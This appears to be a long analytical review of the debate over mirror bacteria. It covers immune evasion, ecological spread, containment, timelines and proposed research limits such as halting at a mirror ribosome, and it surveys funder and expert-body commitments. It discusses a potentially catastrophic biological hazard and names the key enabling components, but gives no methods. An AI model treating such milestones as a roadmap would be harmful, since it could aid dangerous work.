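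None of these experiments used anything like a whole bacterium, which, unlike a drug, multiplies, and which has sugars and fats on its surface as well as protein. Some right-handed material does provoke immunity. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) cite the anthrax bacterium, whose outer capsule is a long chain of right-handed amino acids. A vaccine that joined this material to a carrier protein produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacterium. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless against mirror organisms, but say they would not want to rely on antibodies made without T-cell help.

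Ratmir Derda, a chemist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues think sugars may be a larger exception. Natural sugars do not follow the one-handed rule as strictly as proteins and DNA do, and the mirror image of one sugar chain can contain a part that also occurs in a different, natural chain. An immune sensor that normally binds the natural chain might therefore bind the mirror one too. Zhu (2025) infers in a comment for *Nature* that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on isolated mirror proteins suggest. Derda (2025) announced tests of how the same sugar-binding proteins respond to both mirror-image forms of various sugars in the abstract of an October 2025 talk, *Cross-Chiral Recognition between Proteins and Glycans*. The abstract contains no results, so for now the idea is a reasonable hypothesis that laboratories can test without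 making anything alive.

Cooper and Sweere say that some immune sensors can bind the mirror images of their usual targets, though much more weakly. This partly answers Derda, because even a weak signal might be enough if the right sugar covered a bacterium's surface. They also say that certain immune cells swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, and that the reactive chemicals these cells use to attack what they have swallowed work regardless of handedness.

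How much these surviving defences would help depends on how they connect. Defences that work in parallel can partly cover for each other, but when they work in series, one broken step can disable the rest. As a guide, Cooper and Sweere use people born without one part of the immune system. Some lack a signal that many of the first sensors rely on, and others cannot display protein fragments to T cells. Both groups suffer severe infections from early in life, and 40 per cent or more die despite aggressive treatment. Relman said at the 2025 meeting that everyone would in effect have "a series of profound immune deficiencies" towards a mirror bacterium.

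This comparison shows how badly people fare when a single defence fails, but it may exaggerate the danger. These patients die from ordinary microbes, which eat the body's sugars and can have toxins and invasion tools that work on human cells. A mirror bacterium would lack both advantages. A reviewer of the Kleinman study raised the same doubt, asking how mirror bacteria would cause disease if their means of attack also did not work on human cells, and called the opening claims "a bit overstated".

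Cooper and Sweere agree that such weapons would probably fail but do not think a mirror bacterium would need them. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy immune systems clear them. A mirror bacterium might get in the same way and then multiply, though slowly, because little would remove it. The leaks are well established, but it is an inference that the bacterium would grow fast enough inside the body to kill, and no experiment on a mirror molecule can confirm it. The case is also weaker for plants and insects, because biologists have studied their immune systems less. The claim that a huge range of species would be vulnerable is therefore less certain than the claim about mice and people.

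### Viruses, predators and spread

Like Isaacs, George Church and the writer Ed Regis once saw the separateness of mirror life as an attraction. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, their book *Regenesis* presented it as a form of containment. But if other organisms cannot interact with mirror life, they also cannot eat or infect it.

The case that mirror bacteria would resist attack is strongest for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to copy its genes, and a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read them. Nobody has observed this failure, but it follows closely from experiments in which mirror enzymes worked only on molecules of their own handedness. Adamala and colleagues therefore call mirror bacteria intrinsically resistant to phages, without the "may be" they use elsewhere.

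Amoebae and other single-celled grazers are harder to predict. They might swallow a mirror bacterium by accident, but Cooper and Sweere think they would have trouble tracking it down and could not digest it. An experiment with mirror DNA gives this some support. When researchers put short DNA sequences in pond water, the ordinary version lasted a day, while the mirror version could still be copied after a year, evidently because natural enzymes have great difficulty breaking down mirror molecules. But a living cell also has to survive drying and temperature changes, and its handedness would give it almost no protection from those.

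At the Washington workshop, speakers including Esvelt and Cooper, both among the 38, listed the vulnerability of mirror organisms to predators as an open question. Cooper and Sweere think that grazing predators could evolve the ability to digest mirror food, but expect this to happen late. Ordinary predators would gain little from adapting until mirror bacteria were common, while the bacteria would be under pressure to adapt to the ordinary world from the first day.

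The argument that one infected pond could lead to a global disaster relies on an analogy with invasive species, which can multiply quickly where they have no natural enemies. Animals, travellers and ocean currents would carry mirror bacteria to new places, as they carry other microbes. Cooper and Sweere accept that many arrivals might die out, but they worry that any population that established itself would be nearly impossible to remove, so the risk would build up with every arrival. If each arrival had a one per cent chance of establishing itself, a hundred independent arrivals would give about a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. The real chance per arrival is unknown and could be zero in many places.

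Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams warned at the workshop about survivorship bias. Biologists study living organisms, which are the ones that succeeded, and the fossil record contains many that did not. The best-known invasive species are likewise the successful ones. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with invasive species as a forecast of how easily a mirror bacterium would spread. It has less force against the claim that one might spread, because a few successful invasions are enough to support that claim. Karl Thompson, another speaker, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, particularly on competition with natural cells.

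Mirror life might also exist already, a possibility that Zhu mentions too. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that microbiologists cannot grow an estimated 99 per cent of microbes with their usual methods, and wonder whether some fail to grow because they need molecules of the opposite handedness. If so, the living world may already cope with mirror organisms, and the danger would be smaller. They stress that they have no evidence of this and that the technical report gives compelling arguments against it. The possibility is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to make a mirror bacterium.

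### Containment and treatment

A laboratory could keep a mirror bacterium behind several barriers, as laboratories do with dangerous viruses, but past accidents are evidence against relying on such barriers. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to high-risk pathogens. Most were accidents, and the true number is probably higher. That is a low rate for four decades of work worldwide. People can usually contain the consequences when an ordinary pathogen escapes, but a single escape of a mirror bacterium might be permanent.

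Scientists could also make the organism depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would improve safety by making an accidental release less likely to spread. They argue that it would not provide security, which requires the organism to stay harmless even if someone wants to misuse it, because once a safeguarded mirror bacterium existed, making one without the safeguards would be comparatively easy. They infer this from how laboratories alter ordinary bacteria, and critics have concentrated on other parts of the argument.

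Medicines could help some patients infected with mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere expect certain existing antibiotics to be as potent against mirror bacteria as against ordinary ones because they are achiral or equal mixtures of both mirror-image forms. Most antibiotics are chiral, and Kleinman and colleagues used the symmetry method to test four of them, trying the mirror image of each drug on 18 ordinary bacteria. Three had no effect at any concentration tested. The fourth slightly affected a few of the bacteria but was at least 500 times weaker than the normal drug. The ordinary versions of these drugs would therefore probably fail against mirror bacteria. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports a similar result from computer models. One reviewer of the laboratory study called it a reasonable substitute test but objected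 to extending the result to all antibiotics, since some mirror-image compounds are known to kill ordinary bacteria.

By the same logic, the mirror images of existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, if people can tolerate them. Kleinman and colleagues gave mice single doses and found no toxicity severe enough to rule out further development, although two of the four drugs killed every mouse at the highest dose. Together with the antibody results, these findings make some medical protection look feasible.

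Countermeasures against mirror bacteria would still be limited. Antibiotics usually need help from the immune system to clear an infection, and patients whose immunity has failed can die even on effective drugs. Cooper and Sweere argue that every patient with a mirror infection might be in that position. Nobody could treat the world's soils, rivers and wild animals. Even a mirror phage, which could kill mirror bacteria, would tend to die out as its prey became scarce, and the surviving bacteria could then recover. Adamala and colleagues conclude that countermeasures could prevent only a fraction of the harm. This may be too pessimistic for people in rich countries, but the problem of scale is hard to dispute for ecosystems.

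### How soon, and at what cost

In the 2024 statement, Adamala and colleagues expected that building a mirror organism would take at least ten years and a great deal of money, but they gave no upper limit. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that the group had argued mirror organisms could be built within 10 to 30 years. DeMarco repeats this range and adds a cost of about half a billion dollars, but credits both only to "researchers" and doesn't explain how they estimated the cost. The technical report compares an attempt to finish within ten years to the Human Genome Project, which cost far more than half a billion dollars. The two cost estimates may be compatible, since a faster project would cost more, but neither is precise enough to use for planning.

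Estimates have remained imprecise. Cooper and Sweere wrote in 2026 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist "within the next few decades". They warned that the field is hard to predict because a breakthrough can remove a major obstacle, while a step that looks simple can prove difficult.

Zhu, who leads a laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou, thinks the obstacles to making mirror bacteria are much greater than the public debate suggests. His group spent nearly four years making the longest single mirror protein reported so far, with about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a much simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, and he says success is still years away. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of components, some of them still uncharacterised, and nobody can yet assemble a self-reproducing cell even from ordinary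 parts. Restrictions could affect Zhu's own research, but he also knows these difficulties at first hand.

Zhu does not give a date, and his account is compatible with the 38 authors' estimate. They also say that nobody can build a mirror bacterium now, but they disagree with him about when to act. Zhu proposes that governments treat the creation of the first self-reproducing cell of natural chirality as a checkpoint. He argues that making a mirror version would be much harder, so there would still be time to write rules, and everyone would know more by then. Adamala and colleagues fear that once chemists could make the mirror-image parts, much of the method used to build the natural cell would also work for a mirror cell. If so, the time between the two might be short, and governments might spend most of it negotiating.

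Artificial intelligence could bring the date forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says experts expect AI may overcome current obstacles to making mirror molecules and machinery, and that it may speed up the field, but does not say by how many years. It reports that participants at a National Academies workshop saw a use for AI in designing mirror proteins for medicine. Zhu's account suggests design is only part of the difficulty, since his group has also spent years on the chemistry. AI can also help assess the risk. Derda uses machine learning to study how sugar-binding proteins recognise mirror sugars. Without any published estimate of how much AI will speed up the field, it is sensible to put less trust in the far end of the 10-to-30-year range.

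### Who has to prove what

In most of biology, a researcher who doubted the danger would do the experiment. But releasing a mirror bacterium into a pond or injecting one into a mouse would create the hazard the experiment was meant to measure. A reassuring result would cover only a few species and conditions, and an alarming one might come too late to prevent harm. Somebody therefore has to decide with incomplete evidence, and the answer depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

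Imperiale and Casadevall put the burden of proof on the person who wants to do the work. They apply three questions that they first developed for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. They ask whether the research solves a problem that humanity must solve to protect itself from a significant threat, whether people with the right expertise have weighed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They think most work on mirror molecules meets these criteria. In their view, creating a mirror organism fails the first because there are safer ways to get its products. On the second, they note that experts have been holding these discussions. They think it fails the third because even a remote chance of escape matters if an escape could be an existential disaster.

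Zhu would put more of the burden on those who want restrictions. He writes that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. Ellington compared the warning about mirror life to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". Zhu adds that if a danger this distant justifies a halt, the same reasoning would justify precautionary rules across chemistry, physics and computer science.

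He has identified a real weakness in arguments from extreme risk. If a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, then a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of about 800 lives. If the imagined disaster is large enough, this arithmetic can justify blocking almost anything. A precautionary rule therefore needs some way to separate serious warnings from invented ones.

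The case against mirror bacteria does fairly well by that standard. Its central claims about immunity and phages rest on experiments with real molecules, and its weaker claims about ecology are at least specific enough to test. The benefits of making the bacteria are also unusually small, because chemists can already make mirror medicines without mirror cells. Transistors and electricity, by contrast, transformed the economy, and nobody had another way to get most of what they offered. If Adamala and colleagues are wrong, scientists lose some years of work on a difficult goal they can return to later, whereas if Ellington is wrong and someone has built the organism, the damage may be irreversible. These reasons justify a halt on making mirror organisms even if the probability of disaster is fairly low. They do not settle what to do about useful research that stops several steps short of a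 mirror organism, where the benefits are larger and the danger is more remote.

Putting the burden on the builders is fair only if they have some way to meet it. The most informative safe experiment may be one that Cooper and Sweere suggest, which is to grow ordinary bacteria among mirror nutrients and see how they cope and adapt. By symmetry, this imitates a mirror bacterium in the natural world. If a wide range of bacteria starved or were poisoned even with realistic amounts of achiral food present, that would seriously weaken the first step of the argument, on which the rest depends. If they grew well, Ellington's objection would be much weaker.

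Immunologists could test whether mirror sugars, fats and proteins trigger the body's initial immune response. Joel Schneider and Purvesh Khatri suggested at the workshop that researchers agree on a set of mirror components and try them in animals or in organoids, which are small laboratory-grown tissues. A strong response to common surface molecules would support Derda's view and weaken the claim that mirror bacteria would go unnoticed. Ecologists could examine how far grazing and chemical attacks between microbes depend on molecular handedness, and measure what share of bacterial deaths they cause. These studies would respect the limit Adamala and colleagues set, that research on the danger should not produce mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

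These tests are better at showing that one step of the argument is wrong than at settling whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous. For example, a mirror sugar might trigger a defensive response in a cell in a dish, but the same response might not save an animal in which the bacteria were already multiplying. James Wagstaff, who had visited Glass with Relman in 2024, told the workshop that the field needed a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments. It would help if critics and supporters agreed beforehand which results would change their minds, so that researchers knew what to look for as "compelling evidence".

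## Deciding which research to stop and which to allow

In a September 2025 *Nature* article by Mark Peplow, John Glass said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be "a bad thing". People agree much less about research that could lead to it. Laboratories already make mirror proteins and copy mirror DNA, usually to develop medicines or understand basic biology, and some of what they learn would also help somebody build a mirror cell. In the *Nature* essay *Mirror of the unknown*, Zhu (2025) complained that the conversation had moved abruptly to "hard limits on basic research and funding".

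People disagree partly because the 2024 statement can be read in two opposite ways. According to *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), one reader might think it permits all research until making the bacterium is almost trivial, while another might think it forbids any research that could someday help, which would include all of biochemistry. Two of the five people making this complaint, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the statement.

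Critics of the 2024 call are a little hard on it, since the 38 scientists did name some research to stop and some to allow. But much research falls into neither group, including the most disputed project, the mirror ribosome.

A rule can sort research by the researcher's goal or by what the laboratory produces, and the 2024 statement uses some of both. Evans and colleagues prefer to let work proceed in stages, stopping for review at set points.

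### Judging research by its goal

The main recommendation in 2024 was to stop research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium. A funder can apply this rule by reading a proposal, without knowing which molecules matter. The rule would have applied to the mirror-cell project that NSF funded in 2019, because the team stated its goal when it was still far from building such a cell. It does not restrict drug chemists, who have no use for the organism.

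A rule based on research goals is hard to apply because one experiment can serve several purposes. Under such a rule, a funder would have had to reject Michael Kay's work while he still called it a step towards a mirror organism, but could have paid another chemist to make the same molecules as possible drugs. A rejected applicant could also rewrite the proposal around a different goal without necessarily being dishonest, since most basic research has more than one possible use.

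A rule against research that aims to create mirror life would not stop someone planning an attack, who would hide that aim. It would also stop few honest researchers, since the co-authors writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody still pursuing mirror life. The rule may help to keep it that way, because a student who learns that no respectable funder will support a goal will probably choose another. But laboratories could also bring a mirror bacterium within reach without intending to, by making one useful part after another, and a rule about goals would not prevent that.

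### Barring particular components

Adamala and colleagues therefore added a rule that applies whatever the research is for. It would bar anyone from producing a mirror genome (a bacterium's full set of genes in mirror form), a full mirror proteome (all of its proteins in mirror form), or any "equivalent set" of genes or proteins that would make it possible to build a mirror cell.

A rule like this is harder to argue around, because an inspector needs to know only what a laboratory has made. The word "equivalent" prevents a laboratory from evading the rule by leaving out one unimportant gene and calling the set incomplete. It also makes the boundary vague, because nobody can say exactly which collection of proteins would be enough until somebody builds a synthetic cell. Several laboratories could also each make part of the set for their own reasons without any of them breaking the rule.

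Adamala and colleagues suggested considering a system to track purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and of short strands already assembled from them. An agency that collected reports from suppliers might notice a pattern of orders that no single funder could see. Most orders would be innocent, though, so a purchase could be a reason to ask questions but would prove very little. Zhu writes that dozens of groups, including some at drug companies, have made and studied mirror molecules over the past three decades.

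A ban can cover more research than intended if it names the wrong components. Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave examples of overly broad bans at the National Academies workshop in September 2025. In the 1990s, people who wanted to stop the cloning of babies often wrote bans that also covered pure laboratory work. Early bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research too, because their drafters had defined a fetus as the product of conception. A rule against making "mirror proteins" would likewise outlaw drug candidates that cannot reproduce. Adamala and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold at a full set of components.

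The problem with a high threshold is that a laboratory can get close to it without breaking any rule. The 38 authors proposed as a general test that anyone trying to create a mirror organism should still face several steps that are scientifically difficult, expensive and slow. By that test, a component is worth barring if having it would leave too few such steps.

The exemptions are broad. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for research, for example as catalysts or aptamers, which are short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen target. Drug developers could keep using mirror amino acids in medicines. However, the exemption covers work "not aimed at the creation of a mirror bacterium", so it again depends on judging the goals of research, which has the same weaknesses here.

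The scientists' exemption for synthetic-cell research is even looser. They wrote that "much" of this research does not directly enable a mirror bacterium and should continue, but did not say which part does. This matters because, as they warn, much of the method for making an ordinary synthetic cell would carry over to a mirror one. In effect, they have chosen to let synthetic-cell research continue because it is valuable science, and to rely on restraint in work on mirror components. That seems a reasonable choice, but it means that the restrictions on mirror components will matter more each time synthetic-cell research succeeds.

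### Stopping at set points for review

Evans and colleagues picture the research as a slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and a released mirror bacterium at the bottom. They would put barriers across the slope, and researchers would stop at each one while scientists and the public weigh the benefits and risks of going further. They could then keep the barrier or move it down the slope. The idea resembles an expert committee's 2016 plan for gene drives, under which researchers would test modified mosquitoes in containment, then in the field, and then monitor them after release, with a chance to stop at every step.

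In their view, a barrier works only if everyone can tell which side an experiment is on and the difference between the sides matters morally. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is weak because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. A limit on human-animal embryos based on the animal's intelligence would be weak even if researchers could measure intelligence, because a continuous scale gives no reason to stop at rats instead of pigs. Their model of a good barrier is the one between editing a patient's own cells and making edits that descendants inherit, which they say has held for 50 years.

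The Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed the line against implanting gene-edited embryos in women, a case that Charo raised at the National Academies workshop. The line was clear enough for everyone to recognise the violation, but it did not stop him. His violation affected a small number of children, but a single violation of a rule against mirror bacteria might be irreversible, so an easily recognised line is worth less here than it was in gene editing.

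Evans and colleagues suggest five possible barriers. Researchers could stop before building an ordinary ribosome from scratch, before building a mirror ribosome, or before enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall. They could also go further but not make any mirror cell that can reproduce, or any that can reproduce outside tightly controlled conditions.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in most of these stopping points. Stopping at the ordinary ribosome would rule out useful biology that has nothing to do with mirror life. By the time someone was ready to enclose mirror machinery, scientists and companies might have invested too much to turn back. It is hard to see why anyone would work towards a cell they could never allow to reproduce. A cell that can live only in a laboratory is the kind of safeguarded organism that Adamala and colleagues said nobody should make,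 because someone could remove the safeguards. That leaves the mirror ribosome, which Evans and colleagues say "could serve as the prohibited step for now".

Any stopping point has to be set before research reaches it. Michael Imperiale, a former member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, described to the National Academies workshop what happens otherwise. Two laboratories had produced bird flu viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air, and the US government found out only when the scientists submitted their papers. The board first advised them to keep the exact mutations out of general circulation, then later recommended publishing both papers in revised form. By the time it reviewed the work, it was too late to decide whether anyone should make the viruses.

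Reviews also need a rule for when they end. Charo recalled that in 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", without defining the term. She considered this a prohibition in disguise. Evans and colleagues want the public to help decide about barriers, perhaps through a representative group that makes formal recommendations, but they do not say what the group would have to find before moving a barrier. Without a criterion, barriers might never move in a cautious field, and reviews might become a formality in an ambitious one.

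### The mirror ribosome

Evans and colleagues favour halting research before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. They argue that no mirror cell could live without one, that stopping there would interfere less with ordinary biology, and that it would be "crystal clear" if somebody had made one.

Andrew Ellington told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it might lead to a system that copies itself. He is very sceptical of the rest of the warning, so his support on this point carries some weight.

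Others at the workshop doubted that mirror bacteria would be easy to make. Joel Schneider said significant technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a self-reproducing organism, and Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might limit progress. Devaraj and Douglas Cameron pointed out that even an ordinary ribosome is very hard to make from scratch.

Zhu provides the best evidence for the doubters, although he was writing about synthetic cells in general. Researchers have been able to extract working ribosomes from ordinary cells for decades, but no laboratory has used them, with the rest of the cell's machinery, to make all of a cell's essential components in a test tube. Since ordinary ribosomes have not led to a synthetic cell, a mirror ribosome is unlikely to lead quickly to a mirror cell. Zhu also expects the simplified mirror ribosome that his group is building to make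 only short chains and small proteins, of perhaps 300 amino acids.

Ordinary ribosomes have not led to a synthetic cell, which is a good reason to think that a mirror ribosome would be a long way from an organism today. It is a weaker guide to the future, because ordinary ribosomes have not led to a cell only because nobody yet knows how to put one together. If somebody works that out using ordinary molecules, any mirror ribosome that already exists will be much closer to a mirror cell, even without further work on the ribosome.

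That also weakens Zhu's proposal to use the first self-reproducing ordinary cell as the checkpoint for writing rules. The further mirror research has gone by then, the less time there will be to write them. The checkpoint would be safer if governments had already decided what to do about the mirror ribosome.

Zhu's simplified design also casts doubt on the claim that everyone would know when a laboratory had built a mirror ribosome. Evans and colleagues note that one laboratory has already developed parts of one. A rule would have to specify how complete or capable the ribosome must be before it counts, and a group that stopped slightly short might still have most of the knowledge it needed. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, another of the 38 authors, asked the workshop for technical milestones that were "clear, well-defined, unambiguous". Of the milestones suggested so far,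 the mirror ribosome probably comes closest to meeting that standard, but it still needs a definition.

The loss from stopping there is also uncertain. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome "would probably drastically accelerate pharmaceutical discovery", because it could mass-produce mirror peptides (short protein chains) for testing. Chemists can already make such molecules without one, and Zhu's group has chemically synthesized a longer mirror protein than he expects his ribosome to produce. So the gain would be in speed and variety, and a halt would delay some drugs without making them impossible, though nobody has estimated the delay. Zhu declares competing interests and has spent years on the project, but he also knows better than most people what a mirror ribosome could do.

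Imperiale proposed that anyone reviewing a risky experiment ask whether researchers could solve the same problem by a safer method, even a slower one. A drug company that needs one mirror peptide usually could, but a company that wants to screen millions may not be able to.

### Three projects under three rules

The differences between the rules are clearest when they are applied to the same work. Suppose three groups want to make mirror molecules but not a mirror bacterium. A company wants to make a short mirror peptide as a medicine, a university group wants to build a mirror ribosome to help discover such medicines, and another laboratory wants to make a complete set of mirror genes to show that chemists can produce mirror DNA on that scale.

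| Project | Rule about goals | Component rule of Adamala and colleagues | Staged rule with a halt at the mirror ribosome, from Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror peptide for a medicine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mirror ribosome for drug discovery | Allowed | Not named | Stopped, pending review |
| Complete mirror gene set | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |

The decision to allow work on the mirror-image peptide is easy because the peptide cannot reproduce, is far from a full set of the parts a cell needs, and can be made without a mirror ribosome.

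On a plain reading, the component rule allows a mirror ribosome, which contains many mirror parts but far fewer than a whole bacterium needs. Adamala and colleagues described the components to prevent as "including" full sets of genes and proteins, which leaves room to add others, and they recommended reviewing the measures as science advances. A regulator could therefore add the ribosome later, but the current statement contains nothing against it.

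The 38 authors would bar the making of a complete mirror genome. Evans and colleagues reason that a mirror cell cannot exist without a mirror ribosome, so laboratories could safely make mirror versions of all the other components. Their rule would therefore allow the genome and most of the proteins. This is safe only as long as nobody builds the ribosome. If one group did, the other parts and the knowledge of how to make them would already exist.

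Neither rule covers both projects, but using them together would be fairly simple. A combined rule would bar full sets of genes or proteins and also stop work at the mirror ribosome. It would give up more benefits than either rule alone, mainly faster drug discovery, but it would not depend on one limit being obeyed everywhere. The rule about goals would still be useful as a first filter, since it is the only one of the three that would stop a project before the laboratory had made anything.

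### How wide a gap to leave

A RAND scientist, replying to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that even a well-designed set of stopping points would be too weak. The scientist said they had designed rules for legitimate researchers and had not allowed enough for people who want to cause a catastrophe. Governments can limit the damage when someone breaks the rules on other dangerous technologies, but they might not get the chance with mirror life. The scientist therefore wants a "firebreak", a gap too wide for illegitimate groups to cross even with everything that respectable laboratories had published.

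Evans and colleagues look for a line that researchers can recognise and that marks a real difference. Someone planning a firebreak would instead start from what a malicious group could do unaided and stop legitimate work well before that point. This is close to the test in the 2024 statement, that several hard steps should always remain, but the RAND writer is more willing to acknowledge that a firebreak might rule out useful science "in a manner that might seem excessive" for any other hazard.

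A ban that stops research well short of making a mirror bacterium cannot keep the same limit for long. As techniques become cheaper, a small group can manage steps that once needed a national programme, so the limit would have to move back towards ordinary chemistry. Eventually it would reach the mirror drugs that everyone wants to protect. Such a broad ban also depends on the case that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic, and would be very hard to justify if that case weakened.

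Kate Adamala, replying in the same discussion, supported the staged approach. She thought the field would then depend less on luck for the right expert to raise the alarm as a worrying idea came closer to reality. She had a different failure in mind from the RAND writer. She was thinking of well-meaning researchers who miss a danger, as she had done herself. A review helps these researchers a great deal but does little to stop someone who intends harm.

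Gerald Epstein, also of RAND, told Imperiale at the National Academies workshop that weighing benefits against risks is not enough "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth." Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk, and said he had meant his questions to cover the whole range of mirror research. It is probably right to weigh costs and benefits for a new mirror enzyme but to rule out a mirror organism entirely. The mirror ribosome is a harder case because people disagree about whether it is more like the enzyme or the organism.

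### What legitimate research stands to lose

Zhu lists many benefits of mirror molecules. Companies and universities are developing dozens of them as possible drugs for cancer, infections, inflammation and metabolic disease. Mirror glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary sugar but provides no calories. Mirror DNA could store data for a long time, and mirror enzymes for breaking down plastic waste might last longer than natural ones.

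Almost everything on the list is a mirror molecule, which Adamala and colleagues would not restrict. The list is therefore a strong argument against a broad ban on mirror chemistry, but a weak one against what the 38 authors recommended. Smith told the workshop that the clearest lesson he took from the Manchester meeting was the importance of protecting work on mirror medicines.

Zhu still has reason to worry, because people less careful than those who wrote the recommendations may apply them. Evans and colleagues fear that the article will persuade readers that research should stop where it is. A cautious funder may find it simpler to refuse any project with "mirror" in the title than to distinguish work on mirror peptides from work on precursors to mirror bacteria.

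Loose language makes this more likely. Imperiale asked the workshop to keep "mirror biology", meaning molecules, separate from "mirror life", meaning cells that reproduce. He had seen the debate over risky virus research lose all such distinctions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025, the headline of the Smithsonian magazine article already confused the two by describing mirror life as "synthetic molecules". The article also quoted Adamala as telling *Nature* that "there is no benefit of mirror biology" that normal biology could not provide in other ways. Her remark matches the statement she signed if she meant only organisms, but goes well beyond it if she also meant molecules, which the statement says have applications "worth pursuing".

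Zhu would prefer not to single out mirror research. He points out that mirror molecules could be toxic, or so useful that they become pollutants, and that engineered molecules and organisms of ordinary handedness can also be dangerous. He wants guidelines that cover them all, and more than a dozen researchers, including him, have begun to define limits based on whether a molecule or organism could endanger health or the environment. He is right that handedness is not dangerous in itself, but a rule against making harmful things works only when people can tell beforehand what is harmful, and they disagree about whether a mirror bacterium would be. Under the 2024 recommendations, researchers at least know what not to make while the argument continues.

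Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put a moratorium in place. People had warned him not to "cast too wide a net" and so stop valuable work.

A poll at a 2025 workshop on mirror life suggests that this hesitation is common. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, report that 31 per cent of participants opposed a prohibition, 27 per cent supported one, and about two in five did neither. But 80 per cent said that governments should already be considering regulation, and 6 per cent disagreed. The participants were not a random sample, and they may have understood "prohibition" in different ways. Still, their answers fit the rest of the debate, in which most participants want rules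 early but have not settled what the rules should forbid.

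## Turning a statement into commitments, and checking that they hold

Researchers disagree about mirror ribosomes, but hardly anyone in the debate defends making a mirror bacterium. Since December 2024, a biotechnology conference, the World Health Organization (WHO), two UN advisory panels, several funders and a pair of American and Chinese security groups have issued warnings or recommendations about mirror organisms. Of these, only the funders committed to a specific action, which was to withhold their own money.

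### What funders have promised

A funder can stop a project without a new law by declining to pay for it. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that directs donors' money to science, announced on 18 November 2025 that it would not fund research towards creating mirror organisms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose Matter-to-Life programme covers research of this kind, has also ruled out funding work towards that goal.

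According to The Biologist, several American funders have either refused to support research aimed at mirror life or made clear that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. The second condition covers more people, including those with no interest in mirror cells, and is harder to obey because grantees have to guess how others might use their results. UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, did less. In October 2025 it added mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk", which draws attention to the subject but doesn't rule out funding.

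A refusal to fund this work matters most when it comes from a funder that would otherwise have paid for it. Public bodies paid for much of the earlier work. Besides the NSF grant of 2019, The Biologist lists support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China for a "mirror-image central dogma", meaning mirror versions of the machinery that copies genes and turns them into proteins. The European Commission funded a consortium called MirrorBio with similar goals. These projects have since shrunk or ended, but that doesn't mean their funders have ruled out new ones. A public refusal from the Chinese foundation or the Commission would probably do more than another from a private philanthropy.

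Funders can also reverse these policies at any time, and researchers who get money elsewhere can ignore them. But unlike a recommendation, a refusal to fund needs no separate enforcement, because the applicant doesn't get the money.

### What expert bodies have recommended

In 2025, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement at the Spirit of Asilomar conference, named after the 1975 meeting in California where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The 2024 statement had asked for evidence that the dangers would not be "extraordinary". The 2025 wording is a little stricter, because a risk can be severe without being extraordinary. Participants at a Paris conference on mirror life that year also largely agreed that nobody should create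 it.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which advises the UN's education, science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) used the firmest wording in February 2026. Their *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* called for national and international frameworks against mirror life and reaffirmed "the shared view that such organisms should never be created", with no exception for reassuring evidence.

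Neither CACDA nor NTI is part of a government. Their statement came out of "Track II" talks, in which experts from two countries meet unofficially to explore ideas. CACDA's secretary-general and an NTI vice president signed it. The statement is good evidence that specialists in the two countries can agree to reject mirror organisms entirely, but it does not commit the Chinese or US government to anything.

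Some other bodies that people count as supporters asked for less. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety (ZKBS) warned in September 2025 that mirror bacteria could pose serious risks, but it called for "a broad scientific and societal debate" rather than a halt. It also wanted applied research on mirror molecules to continue.

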